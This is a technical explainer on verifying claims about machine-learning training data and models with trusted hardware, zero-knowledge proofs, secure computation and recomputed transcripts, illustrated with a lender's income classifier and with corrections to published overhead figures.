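Duddu and colleagues ran Laminator on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and no graphics chip (GPU), using three datasets. The first, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), has 48,842 census records, which they split into halves for training and testing. The second has about 23,700 photographs of faces, from which a model predicts whether the person is under 30. The third has 50,000 film reviews, which a model sorts into positive and negative. They trained a smaller and a larger neural network on each dataset. The lender's classifier corresponds to the larger income model, which has 308,482 parameters and reached 81.09% accuracy.

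The overhead was the time spent hashing the inputs and outputs and obtaining the quote. It was compared with the time for the rest of the job, from reading the data to storing the results. Obtaining the quote took between 17 and 32 milliseconds regardless of the model. Hashing time rose with file size, from 6 milliseconds for 2 MB of census records to 1.1 seconds for 100 MB of photographs.

Attesting a distribution added 0.36% to the running time for the income data and 2.05% for the faces. The 0.36% is this low because the job includes ten seconds of data preparation. Counting the women took 4 milliseconds, and hashing and signing took 36. Still, 36 milliseconds is negligible for a developer that has to do this once per dataset. Counting the women separately for each income class took 10 milliseconds, so a lender that wants the more detailed figure would add only 6 milliseconds.

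An accuracy attestation added at most 0.35% to the running time, and a proof of training added at most 0.32%. The 0.32% was for the smaller income model, whose whole job took 11 seconds. Training the larger face model took almost 11 hours, and the proof added 1.4 seconds. Training would have been much faster on a GPU, but even if it had taken only six and a half minutes, those 1.4 seconds would have added less than 0.4%.

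These percentages leave out any slowdown from running the job inside an enclave, because the job in the comparison runs in one too. They also leave out the time needed to start the enclave. *Machine Learning Property Attestation* (2024), a poster from the same project, reports that this took 32 to 36 seconds in an early prototype. That is about three times as long as it took to train the lender's classifier, though it would hardly matter for the larger models.

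A larger obstacle is that SGX restricts Laminator to small models. Asokan notes that language models need GPUs for realistic performance, and his group built a separate framework for these models.

### Inference cards

The inference enclave runs the finished model on new inputs. For an input *I* and the model's answer *O*, it produces

Sign(*sk*; "IOAtt", *h(M)*, *h(I)*, *h(O)*),

with the assertion that *O* = *M*(*I*). Duddu and colleagues propose collecting such statements in an "inference card", which describes a single output the way a model card describes a model. Suppose the lender sends in an applicant's record and gets back "$50,000 or less". With the card, it can check that *M* gave this answer for this record and that the developer did not alter the answer on the way. The developer can't later claim that the answer belonged to a different record. The card also extends the chain,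 because *h(M)* leads back to the accuracy figure and, through the proof of training, to the count of women.

The relative overhead is much higher because a single prediction takes so little time. With the smaller income model, the whole prediction job took 0.75 milliseconds, while hashing and the quote took almost 30 milliseconds, an overhead of 3,955%.

Duddu and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this. The developer can attest a batch of predictions for the same customer together, which spreads the cost of one quote over all of them. Or the enclave can generate a key pair of its own when it starts and put the hash of the public key into the 64 bytes of a single quote. After that it signs each prediction in software with the secret key, which takes at most 5 milliseconds. The lender checks the quote once, and from then on only the software signatures. The table shows what each prediction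 costs with a new quote every time and with a software key:

| Model | Parameters | One prediction | Overhead with a quote | Overhead with a software key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, smaller | 12,290 | 0.75 ms | 3,955% | 117% |
| Income, larger | 308,482 | 7.9 ms | 369% | 83% |
| Faces, smaller | 9.2 million | 229 ms | 40% | 30% |
| Faces, larger | 14.7 million | 352 ms | 36% | 29% |
| Reviews, smaller | 0.9 million | 54 ms | 55% | 20% |
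| Reviews, larger | 2.0 million | 101 ms | 44% | 17% |

The last column differs from the published one by a factor of a hundred. Duddu and colleagues give the overhead with a software key as 0.17% to 1.17%, and Asokan's slides repeat this range, but the figures are ratios mislabelled as percentages. For the smaller income model, the overhead is 0.88 milliseconds on a job of 0.75 milliseconds, which is a ratio of 1.17, or 117%. The paper also has two wrong figures for the overhead with quotes. It gives 55% for the larger face model and 82% for the larger review model, but the times it reports give 36% and 44%. The overhead with quotes therefore ranges from 36%, not 39%, to 3,955%.

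The software key helps the small models a lot but the face models only a little. With the larger face model, 97 of the remaining 102 milliseconds go into hashing, mostly of the 59 MB model file, which the enclave rereads for every prediction. A service that kept the model in protected memory between predictions would presumably have to hash it only once. The delay matters little to the lender, since nobody deciding on a loan will notice 30 milliseconds, but it would matter to a service that answers thousands of queries a second.

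### Tampering after the enclave has started

The processor computes MRENCLAVE before the measurer begins to run. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems like Laminator therefore attest only a snapshot of the initial state. If somebody takes control of the program later, the quote looks the same. The paper mentions vulnerabilities in PyTorch and in the loading of "pickle" files, a Python format that developers often use to save models.

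A dishonest developer is well placed to exploit such a flaw because it supplies the files that the measurer reads. It could hide code in a dataset file and get the measurer to run it, and that code could write "8,000" into the output. The lender's checks would all still pass. The second premise, that the measurer does what its name describes, would be false for this run even though an expert had read the measurer's code and found it correct.

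Chantasantitam and colleagues propose a system called EVOLVE to detect this. Before deployment, a compiler rewrites the program so that nearly every write to memory goes through a monitor, as does every call to a function whose address the program computes while running. The monitor checks whether the write or call belongs to the operation the user requested, and it keeps a flag that changes from 1 to 0 at the first violation. The attestation covers this flag along with the hashes of the input and output, so the lender could reject any answer that came with a 0.

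EVOLVE is designed to serve predictions rather than to train models, and it runs on TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. In tests, requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, and 2.13 times as long with multi-layer perceptrons. The income classifier is a multi-layer perceptron, so the developer could expect this protection to roughly double the time per prediction.

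## Attesting the training of large language models

Training a large language model requires GPUs and far more data than Laminator could hold in protected memory. The Pile, a well-known collection of training text, takes up more than 800 GB. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Laminator for such models. It combines a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX with the NVIDIA H100, a GPU that has its own TEE.

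Suppose the developer of the income classifier also sells a small language model that answers loan applicants' questions. The developer first trained the model on a large collection of text, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about loans. The lender wants evidence about both datasets.

### Hashing a dataset that stays on the disk

Training programs usually leave a large dataset on disk and fetch each record only when needed. The developer could replace records on the disk after an initial hash, so PAL\*M hashes each record as it arrives in the protected machine. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary hash of the records in order of arrival would change with every shuffle, so the lender would have no reference value to compare it with.

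PAL\*M solves this with a multiset hash. It turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime *q*. For a dataset *D* with records *d*₁ to *d*ₙ,

MSH(*D*) = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*.

For example, if *q* = 101 and three records hash to 7, 12 and 30, their product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by *q*. If the program reads the third record first, it multiplies 30 by 7 to get 210, keeps the remainder 8, multiplies that by 12, and gets 96 again. It only has to store one number. If the developer changes the third record so that it hashes to 31 instead of 30, the result is 79.

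With a prime as small as 101, the developer could easily find other records that give 96, for example three that hash to 8, 12 and 1. PAL\*M uses a prime of 2,048 bits, which has more than 600 digits. The security of the hash depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows a practical way to solve on ordinary computers at that size.

The formula hashes each record together with its position in the dataset. Without the position, the developer could return record 2 when the program requests record 1, and vice versa. The program would still read every record, but in an order the developer chose, and the order can affect how fairly the finished model treats different groups. With the position included, record 2 produces a different hash when it is returned in place of record 1, so the final hash no longer matches.

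This method requires the program to read every record exactly once. In principle, a verifier could allow for a second complete pass, which would square the hash, but not for a run that uses an unknown part of the data. For such runs, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets a program check single records. The computation needed for each check grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. If a dataset is small enough to fit in protected memory, PAL\*M loads it and hashes it once, as Laminator does.

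### Bringing the GPU into the evidence

TDX protects only what happens on the main processor. If the protected machine sent its calculations to an ordinary GPU, the developer could tamper with them there, and the altered model would still get a valid signature.

The H100 has a confidential mode to prevent this. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a confidential GPU produces an attestation report containing a random challenge from the requester and signs it with its own attestation key. The GPU and the virtual machine also agree on keys and encrypt the traffic between them. PAL\*M includes the GPU's report among its measurements, so one TDX quote covers the virtual machine, the GPU, the inputs and the outputs. If the developer had attached a GPU without a TEE, the report would be missing and the lender would notice.

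With PAL\*M, the lender has to accept more under the first two premises. The hardware from both Intel and NVIDIA must be genuine. The hash that identified a script and its libraries in Laminator now identifies the image of a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so whoever vouches for the measurer has more code to read. The University of Waterloo thesis *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* points out that PAL\*M, like Laminator, cannot detect tampering after launch.

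Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They assumed a developer who controls the host machine, disk and network, but not the inside of the chips. Tamarin confirmed that such a developer could not get a verifier to accept a false attestation. The team had to prove one step by hand: that nobody can feasibly pass off different records under the same multiset hash.

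### Joining the steps from raw text to test score

In the lender's first case, the count of women and the proof of training contained the same hash *h(D)*. With language models, the hashes usually don't match even if everyone is honest. The developer counts things in the raw text *D*, such as how much of it comes from each source, which would be useful for the public summary under Article 53. But it trains on a preprocessed version *D′*, split into tokens and packed into sequences of equal length, which has a different hash. Also, if the training program reads *D′* from the disk, the proof of training contains a multiset hash, whereas a dataset's publisher would normally give an ordinary one.

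Asokan calls these gaps "property disconnects". PAL\*M closes them with two additional attestations. A proof of preprocessing shows that a known program turned *D* into *D′*. For a proof of binding, the measurer computes both kinds of hash from the same dataset and the hardware signs the pair. The lender can then follow the developer's language model from the raw text to a test score, where *F* is the fine-tuning dataset and *E* the test set:

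| Attestation | Main contents | Assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | *h(D)*, amounts of text | *D* contains this much text from each source |
| Preprocessing | *h(D)*, *h(D′)* | The preprocessing program turned *D* into *D′* |
| Binding | *h(D′)*, MSH(*D′*) | Both hashes belong to the same dataset |
| Training | MSH(*D′*), *h(M)* | Training on *D′* produced the model *M* |
| Fine-tuning | *h(M)*, MSH(*F*), *h(M′)* | Further training on *F* turned *M* into *M′* |
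| Evaluation | *h(M′)*, MSH(*E*), score | *M′* achieves this score on *E* |

Someone still has to read the preprocessing program, because if it discards most of the text from one source, the amounts in the first row will be correct for *D* but not for the data the model was trained on.

Developers often quantise a finished model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This changes the model's hash, so PAL\*M also provides an attestation for quantisation. Without that attestation, the lender could not connect the compressed model it receives to the training of the original.

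Many developers skip the first four rows because they start from a model that another company has published. The fine-tuning attestation then shows that *M′* came from a file with the same hash as, say, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It does not cover the data Meta used to train Llama, for which the lender would need a proof of training from Meta.

### What it cost on one GPU

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and one H100 GPU. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on BookCorpus, a collection of 74 million records of text from unpublished novels. They also fine-tuned three newer models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on 52,000 instructions and responses. They did this with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They also tested the three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

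The paper gives each overhead as a share of the total running time, which makes it look smaller than the extra time a developer would notice. For the distribution of an attribute in BookCorpus, the published figure is 42.5%, but the job took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer. The table shows the increase over the time without PAL\*M, calculated from the paper's running times:

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M, data on disk | Increase | Increase with data in memory |
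|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% | 0.02% |
| Preprocessing, 1/100 of BookCorpus | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% | 0.4% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 361.8 min | 369.6 min | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini | 168.2 min | 170.5 min | 1.4% | 0.2% |
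| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% | 3% |
| MMLU, Gemma-3-4B | 13.3 min | 14.4 min | 8% | 1% |
| MMLU, Phi-4-Mini | 8.4 min | 9.4 min | 11% | 1% |

The paper reports an overhead of 2.27% for fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini, but this doesn't match its running times. Quantising Llama took 813 seconds instead of 774, an increase of 5%. This job uses no dataset, so most of the extra time was spent hashing the model.

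The increases vary this much because the multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the program then does with it. That is large relative to the 3.75 milliseconds per record for computing the distribution, but small relative to the 43 milliseconds for training GPT-2 and the 311 for fine-tuning Llama. The two hardware attestations added between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds per job.

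A developer has to measure a dataset only once, so it could probably accept a 74% overhead. The proof of binding is also slow. It took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, so the whole dataset would take more than nine hours, longer than the training run. But the developer only needs to bind the preprocessed version, which should take minutes because the same text is stored in about 572,000 long records instead of 74 million short ones. Chantasantitam and colleagues also tried a multiset hash based on elliptic curves, which cut the hashing overhead by 47%. The running time of their version depends on the data and could leak information about it, so they recommend it only for public datasets.

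When someone uses the finished model, most of the overhead comes from hashing it, which took about 27 seconds for Llama's 15 GB. The overhead tripled the duration of a job with a single question, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, but added only 13% to a chat session with 50 prompts. Even as a share of total time, the chat session's overhead is 11.4%, slightly above the "<11%" that the paper's abstract gives for common operations.

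All these comparisons start from a machine that already runs in confidential mode, so they leave out what that mode costs.

### Atlas: attesting the pipeline

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) treats the problem as one of supply-chain security. Often one company cleans the data, a cloud provider runs the training, and a platform such as Hugging Face distributes the model. Atlas is meant to show whether any of them tampered with the model or left out a step.

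Each company runs a small program alongside its part of the pipeline. The program hashes every input and output file and signs a record of the step with a TEE-generated key. The record also contains the hashes of the records for the step's inputs, so a verifier can work backwards from the finished model to the original data. The records go into a transparency log, a public register where the operator can add entries but nobody can remove one unnoticed. The log also holds the reference values for the files and the software.

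Suppose the developer had paid a cloud provider to fine-tune the lender's language model. Atlas could show that the provider ran the expected software on the expected dataset, after the data cleaning and before the tests. PAL\*M's attestations give more detail about the result of a step, for instance that *M′* scored 60% on *E*. The two approaches are compatible, and Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that Atlas's records could include the kind of properties that Laminator measures.

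However, Atlas's TEE covers only the main processor and the point at which data leaves for the GPU, and the GPU produces no attestation. For a model trained on a GPU, Atlas therefore shows which program sent out the calculations, but the verifier has to assume that the GPU returned the right results. Chantasantitam and colleagues also object that Atlas hashes whole files, so a dataset that stays on the disk could be changed after it is hashed and before it is read.

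The Atlas prototype handled the fine-tuning of both BERT, an older language model, and a model that ranks search results. Spoczynski and colleagues report that it added less than 8% overhead to training in preliminary tests. Later work has focused on how a company might use such records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that checks the signatures and provenance of a model or dataset and admits, quarantines or blocks it.

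### From one GPU to thousands

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained only one model from scratch, GPT-2. The run covered about 590 million tokens, so by the approximation 6 × *N* × *D* it used roughly 4.4 × 10^17 operations. The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25, is about 23 million times as high. A single chip with the speed assumed in the earlier example would need almost 800 years to reach it. Developers of the largest models divide the work among thousands of GPUs, but PAL\*M leaves proofs of distributed training to future work.

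Hashing would probably not be the problem, because multiset hashes are easy to combine. If one machine reads the toy records with hashes 7 and 12, it multiplies them to get 84. Another reads the third record and gets 30. The product of 84 and 30 leaves the same remainder as before, 96. The computing time looks manageable too. Hashing 17 trillion tokens, in records the size of those for GPT-2, would take one processor core about 470 days. Divided among 1,250 machines with eight GPUs each, that is nine hours per machine in a run that lasts 29 days.

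Communication between the machines is harder to attest. After every training step, they exchange gradients, the changes to the weights that each has calculated from its share of the data. One machine that sends false gradients can alter the model on all the others. A verifier would therefore need evidence that every machine ran the attested program and that no gradients came from anywhere else, over hundreds of thousands of steps and despite occasional breakdowns. Systems for federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data, already produce some evidence of this kind. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention VerifiableFL, which attests the inputs and outputs of each party's part of the work.

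Newer hardware than the H100 can protect larger groups of GPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so several H100s in confidential mode have to communicate through the host. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a machine with eight GPUs. In confidential mode, training took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for one with about 43 billion that activates only part of its network at a time. With FP8, a number format that speeds up training by using fewer bits, the 41-billion-parameter model took 24% longer to train in confidential mode. Nearly all of this came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

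Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, though the 13% overhead they report is not a strong selling point. They did not measure the overhead of attestation, so PAL\*M's hashing would add to that figure.

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is bigger. VentureBeat reports that the company announced it at the CES trade show in 2026. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. A run on 10,000 GPUs would still need about 139 of these racks and a network to connect them. On the Blackwell machine, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data has to pass through the main processor. They did not measure how much this slows down a cluster. They expect a new standard for attaching devices to protected machines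 to eventually allow direct transfers.

On the software side, *C8s* (2026) describes a cluster design in which every machine must submit a combined report on its processor and GPUs before joining. This would establish that each machine is genuine. A proof of training would also have to bind the datasets the machines read to the model they produced together. NVIDIA cautions that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

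*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes another option for developers with older GPUs, in which a TEE on the main processor sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU and recomputes a random sample of them. Recomputing more of them makes the TEE more likely to catch a false result but loses more of the GPU's speed advantage.

Trusted hardware can currently support a proof of training for a small model, or of fine-tuning for a medium-sized one, but nobody seems to have published a demonstration for a model anywhere near the EU's threshold. The developer of such a model could attest counts over its datasets, which doesn't require a GPU, but could not prove that it had trained the model on those datasets, so a customer would learn little about the model from the counts.

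The closest published work on training across several GPUs, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), does not use a TEE. It attests the training of a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs by recording a fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeating 1% of the steps as a check. Training took at most 1.19 times as long as it did without attestation.

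## Proofs that do not rest on trusted hardware

Liu and Sharma's method relies on recomputation instead of a chip. Other researchers have used statistics, cryptography or a neutral training service to support the same kind of claim. In the lender's case, the claim is that a third of the records the developer used to train its classifier describe women. The methods differ in whom the lender has to trust, what the developer has to reveal, and how much they cost.

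### Inferring the share of women from the weights

In 2023, before Laminator, Duddu and colleagues tried to infer the property from the trained model. They adapted property inference, an attack in which someone with access to a model works out facts about its training data. The share of women in the data affects the weights, and earlier research had found this effect clearest in the first layer.

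To use this method, the lender needs its own census records from the same population. It draws many datasets from them, with shares of women from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and trains "shadow models" on each. It then trains an attestation classifier to tell from a model's first layer whether its training data had the required share of women. The lender runs this classifier on the first layer of the developer's model, so the developer has to reveal its weights but can keep its data secret. Training 1,000 shadow models on census data took 50 minutes on one GPU, and training ten attestation classifiers took another six minutes.

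Duddu and colleagues tested this on census records, hand X-rays (where the property was the share of female patients), and a citation network of computer science papers (where it was the average number of links per paper). The attestation classifier often confused neighbouring values, so for most values they also accepted the neighbouring ones. A test for 30% women then accepts anything from 20% to 40%, so it cannot enforce a 30% minimum.

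The error rates were still high. The lender can cap either the false accepts or the false rejects at 5%, and the other kind of error then follows:

| Data and required share of women | Honest developers rejected, with false accepts capped at 5% | False claims accepted, with false rejects capped at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Census, 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Census, 20–40% | 77% | 44% |
| Census, 40–60% | 87% | 77% |
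| X-rays, 20–40% | 1% | 0% |
| X-rays, 40–60% | 47% | 35% |

A dishonest developer can also alter the first layer slightly to mislead the attestation classifier, then retrain the other layers to recover the lost accuracy. This worked every time on the citation data. When Duddu and colleagues added such altered models to the classifier's training, the attack stopped working on that data, and they consider the method robust with this defence. But on the census data, 10% of the altered models still passed the test for 20–40% women, and up to 35% passed some of the other tests.

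### Secure two-party computation as a fallback

Duddu and colleagues add a cryptographic check for cases the inference gets wrong. The check uses secure two-party computation, in which two computers calculate a result together without either seeing the inputs. The developer splits every number into two random-looking shares that add up to the number modulo some *Q*, and gives one share to each computer.

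For example, with *Q* = 10, the developer could split three records marked 1, 0 and 1 for "female" into 7 and 4, 2 and 8, and 5 and 6. Working modulo 10, the first computer adds 7, 2 and 5 to get 4, and the second adds 4, 8 and 6 to get 8. Adding 4 and 8 then gives 2, the number of women, though each computer receives only random digits.

If the developer ran one of the two computers, it could flip its share of the final yes-or-no answer. Duddu and colleagues therefore use two servers run by independent companies. The servers count the women and then train the classifier on the same shares, so the developer can't have one dataset counted and another used for training. They send both results to the lender. But the lender has to trust that the two companies follow the protocol and don't pool their shares. The lender also receives the trained model, which this developer wanted to keep private.

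The count uses almost no resources, but the training took 18 to 35 minutes for small networks and sent between 229 and 1,438 GB of data back and forth. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu and colleagues) adds that each new verifier requires another training run. Protocols that tolerate cheating servers need far more resources. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimates the traffic for training an eight-layer image network at up to 5 petabytes, which a cloud company would charge about $450,000 to transfer.

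The hybrid scheme saves money by running the cryptographic check for only some developers. If the lender caps false accepts at 5%, a rejected developer can appeal and pay for the check. With the hardened attestation classifier, 80% of honest developers with a share around 30% would have to appeal, so the first stage would spare only one in five of them the cost of the check.

If a verifier caps false rejects instead, it spot-checks the developers it has accepted. Suppose a regulator has accepted 100 developers, five of them wrongly, and picks 20 at random for the cryptographic check. It catches none of the five if they are all among the 80 it leaves out, which has a probability of

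(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32.

The most likely result, at 42%, is that it catches exactly one. To bring the chance of catching none below 5%, it would have to check 45 developers. These odds may be good enough for a regulator that wants to deter cheating across a market, but they are poor for a lender buying from one of the five, because that developer has an 80% chance of not being checked.

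### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation was correct without seeing its secret inputs. In ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer publishes commitments, which work much like hashes, to its dataset and weights. It also publishes a proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. The lender can later send any audit function, such as "count the women", and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it ran the function on the committed data. The lender learns the answer and the model's architecture, but not the records or the weights.

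To make such a proof, the developer writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, modulo a large prime, and encodes the intermediate values as polynomials. If a value is wrong, two polynomials that should be identical differ, and if their degree is *d*, they can agree at no more than *d* points. The verifier compares them at a random point chosen after the developer has committed to them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prime of about 254 bits, so with polynomials of degree 1,000, a false value would survive one comparison with a probability below 1 in 10^73. The random point usually comes from a hash of the commitments, so the developer can make the proof alone and anyone can check it years later.

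This replaces the first premise, about genuine hardware, with assumptions about cryptography. Some proof systems also need honestly generated public parameters. More than 75 parties helped generate those for one version of ZkAudit, and only one of them needs to have been honest. The second premise remains, since someone has to check that the equations describe training and counting.

Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, but the equations need whole numbers, so the developer has to round. More precision makes the proof slower. For one training step on one image, ZkAudit took 48 seconds at its lowest precision and 328 seconds at its highest. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, point out that existing systems therefore prove the rounded computation and do not directly prove anything about the exact one. Their protocol proves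 that a result is close to the exact value, but it is still theoretical. The rounding hardly matters to the lender as long as the developer sells the rounded model, because the proof is exact for that model.

### How far the proofs have come

The first practical proofs of training, in 2023, covered only logistic regression, a simple kind of model with one weight per attribute. *LAMINATOR* reports that proving one pass through 262,144 records with 1,024 attributes took 72 seconds, including the training itself. That dataset has eleven times as many records as the lender's, so a developer willing to sell a logistic regression could probably have proved its training even then.

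Proofs for neural networks took longer. A system called zkDL (IACR, 2023) needed less than a minute to prove each training step for a network with 200 million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) introduced Kaizen, which combines the proofs of all steps into one. The final proof is about as large as a photograph, and the lender can check it in a tenth of a second however long the training lasted. But generating it took 22 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters. A later version took about 15 minutes per step, so a thousand steps would take about ten days.

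The number of training steps is the main obstacle, even for a small model. In their 2023 census experiments, Duddu and colleagues went through the data 100 times in batches of 64, which takes 37,500 steps for 24,000 records. Even if proving each step took only ten seconds, the full proof would take more than four days, while the classifier itself trains in seconds.

The table compares the 2024 systems with two later ones for language models:

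| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | 48 seconds to 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| zkLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning step on one text | 3 to 13 billion | 5 to 13 minutes, including commitments |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds, after a one-off commitment |

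zkLoRA handles models about a thousand times the size of Kaizen's in less time per step, partly because LoRA trains so few parameters. Proving an entire fine-tuning run is still out of reach for most developers. At 278 seconds per text, the smallest model tested would need more than five months on one GPU for a dataset of 52,000 examples. PAL\*M fine-tuned a slightly larger model on that many examples in about six hours, including attestation, though on a newer GPU.

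Despite its name, which stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how the finished model performs, not the steps that trained it. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This order stops the developer from tuning the model to the test. The score can also be a fairness measure, such as the difference in the model's average error between two groups. Verification takes less than half a second. Liang and colleagues estimated the time needed to produce a complete proof, rather than measuring it, by adding up the times of its separate operations on artificial numbers. Each proof covers 512 tokens, about a page of text, so a long test would need many proofs.

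The lender cannot learn from a score how many women were in the training data. Two other approaches keep the link to the data without proving every training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove that a model is close to the best possible one for the committed dataset. This works for models such as logistic regression, where the training problem is convex and has a well-defined optimum, but not for the income classifier, which is a neural network. It also stops a developer from training many times with different random seeds and proving only the run whose bias suits it, which a step-by-step proof would allow because every step of that run is correct. A TEE-based proof of training also allows this unless the measurer picks the seed.

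*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses proofs to tie a language model's answers to signed information about a dataset, for instance from a hospital. Each proof takes less than a second to make. The paper describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without the data. This is weaker than a proof of training, because the developer never proves that it computed the weights from the records.

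*ZKBoost* (2026) may be the most useful advance for credit scoring. It brings zero-knowledge proofs of training to XGBoost, a popular program for building models from decision trees. Many lenders prefer these models to neural networks.

### Transcripts that a verifier partly recomputes

A developer can also keep a log of the training run and let somebody else repeat parts of it. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order of the training records. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training between saved states, and checks that the resulting weights are about the same. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's "proof-of-training-data" uses transcripts to verify which data went into a model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of such tools as checking that certain records,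 or a certain distribution of records, were present. Developers could evade early versions of these schemes by constructing a false transcript.

Akgül and colleagues conclude that the developer should commit to its data and its training run in advance, which makes it harder to invent a history afterwards. The chance that recomputation exposes a false transcript then depends on how much of it the developer faked. If a transcript has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats ten of them, a developer that invented half of the intervals escapes detection about once in a thousand tries. A developer that slipped extra data into only ten intervals escapes about 90% of the time. Recomputing 1% of the intervals therefore gives good evidence that a training run took place, but weak evidence that the record is complete.

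Another difficulty is deciding what counts as "about the same weights". *Sable* (2026), a system for proving the answers of language models exactly, notes that floating-point results change with the GPU program, the batch size and the order of additions. Either the verifier allows for some difference, and a dishonest developer can try to hide changes within that margin, or both sides control these sources of variation closely enough for the results to match.

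The verifier also has to see the records and weights it recomputes with. The lender therefore can't be the verifier, because the developer won't show it the records or the weights. The method suits a market surveillance authority that already has access to the data under Article 74, or an auditor that both sides accept. The income classifier needs little storage because its weights take up little more than a megabyte, but 100 saved states of an 8-billion-parameter model would fill about 1.5 terabytes.

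### A training platform that signs its own records

The developer can train on somebody else's computer instead of proving anything about its own. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype service for this that they built at Ghent University. The developer uploads its dataset, an untrained or partly trained model, and the training settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the input and output files, records the software environment, and signs a list of all this, called an AI bill of materials.

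The platform uses no TEE, so the lender has to trust whoever operates it, and the developer has to hand over its confidential records. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the service. To prevent developers from tampering with the records, the platform lets them run only approved workflows, not their own code. These workflows currently cover classification and regression on tables and images with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The platform could support the income classifier if its developer rewrote it for TensorFlow, but it could not support a language model.

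Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detected altered files with negligible overhead. The platform's bill of materials links *h(D)* to *h(M)*, as a proof of training does, but it contains no count of women, so the operator would have to add a counting program to its workflow. The operator could also run the whole service inside a TEE later, which would allow a wider range of training programs and reduce how much the lender has to trust the operator.

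### Which method suits which claim

For the claim that the developer trained its classifier on data with a certain share of women, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Whom or what the lender must trust | What stays secret | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack | Data and weights | Under 1% extra for small models, more for large datasets on disk |
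| Inference from the weights | Its own reference data and a method with high error rates | Data only | About an hour of GPU time for census data |
| Two-party computation | Two servers that follow the protocol and don't collude | Data only | 18 to 35 minutes and hundreds of gigabytes for a small network, for every verifier |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Cryptographic assumptions | Data and weights | Minutes per training step; seconds or less to check |
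| Transcript | Whoever recomputes the samples | Nothing from the recomputing party | Storage, plus the share of the training it repeats |
| Signing platform | The platform's operator | Nothing from the operator | Negligible, but only approved workflows |

If the lender only wants to know how many women a dataset contains, it doesn't need a TEE. The count takes one addition per record. Two servers can compute it with 0.01 GB of traffic, and ZkAudit's second stage can prove it without any servers. Zero-knowledge proofs of a finished model's accuracy are becoming practical, even for models with billions of parameters. They are particularly attractive when many customers want to check the same claim, because the developer makes the proof once.

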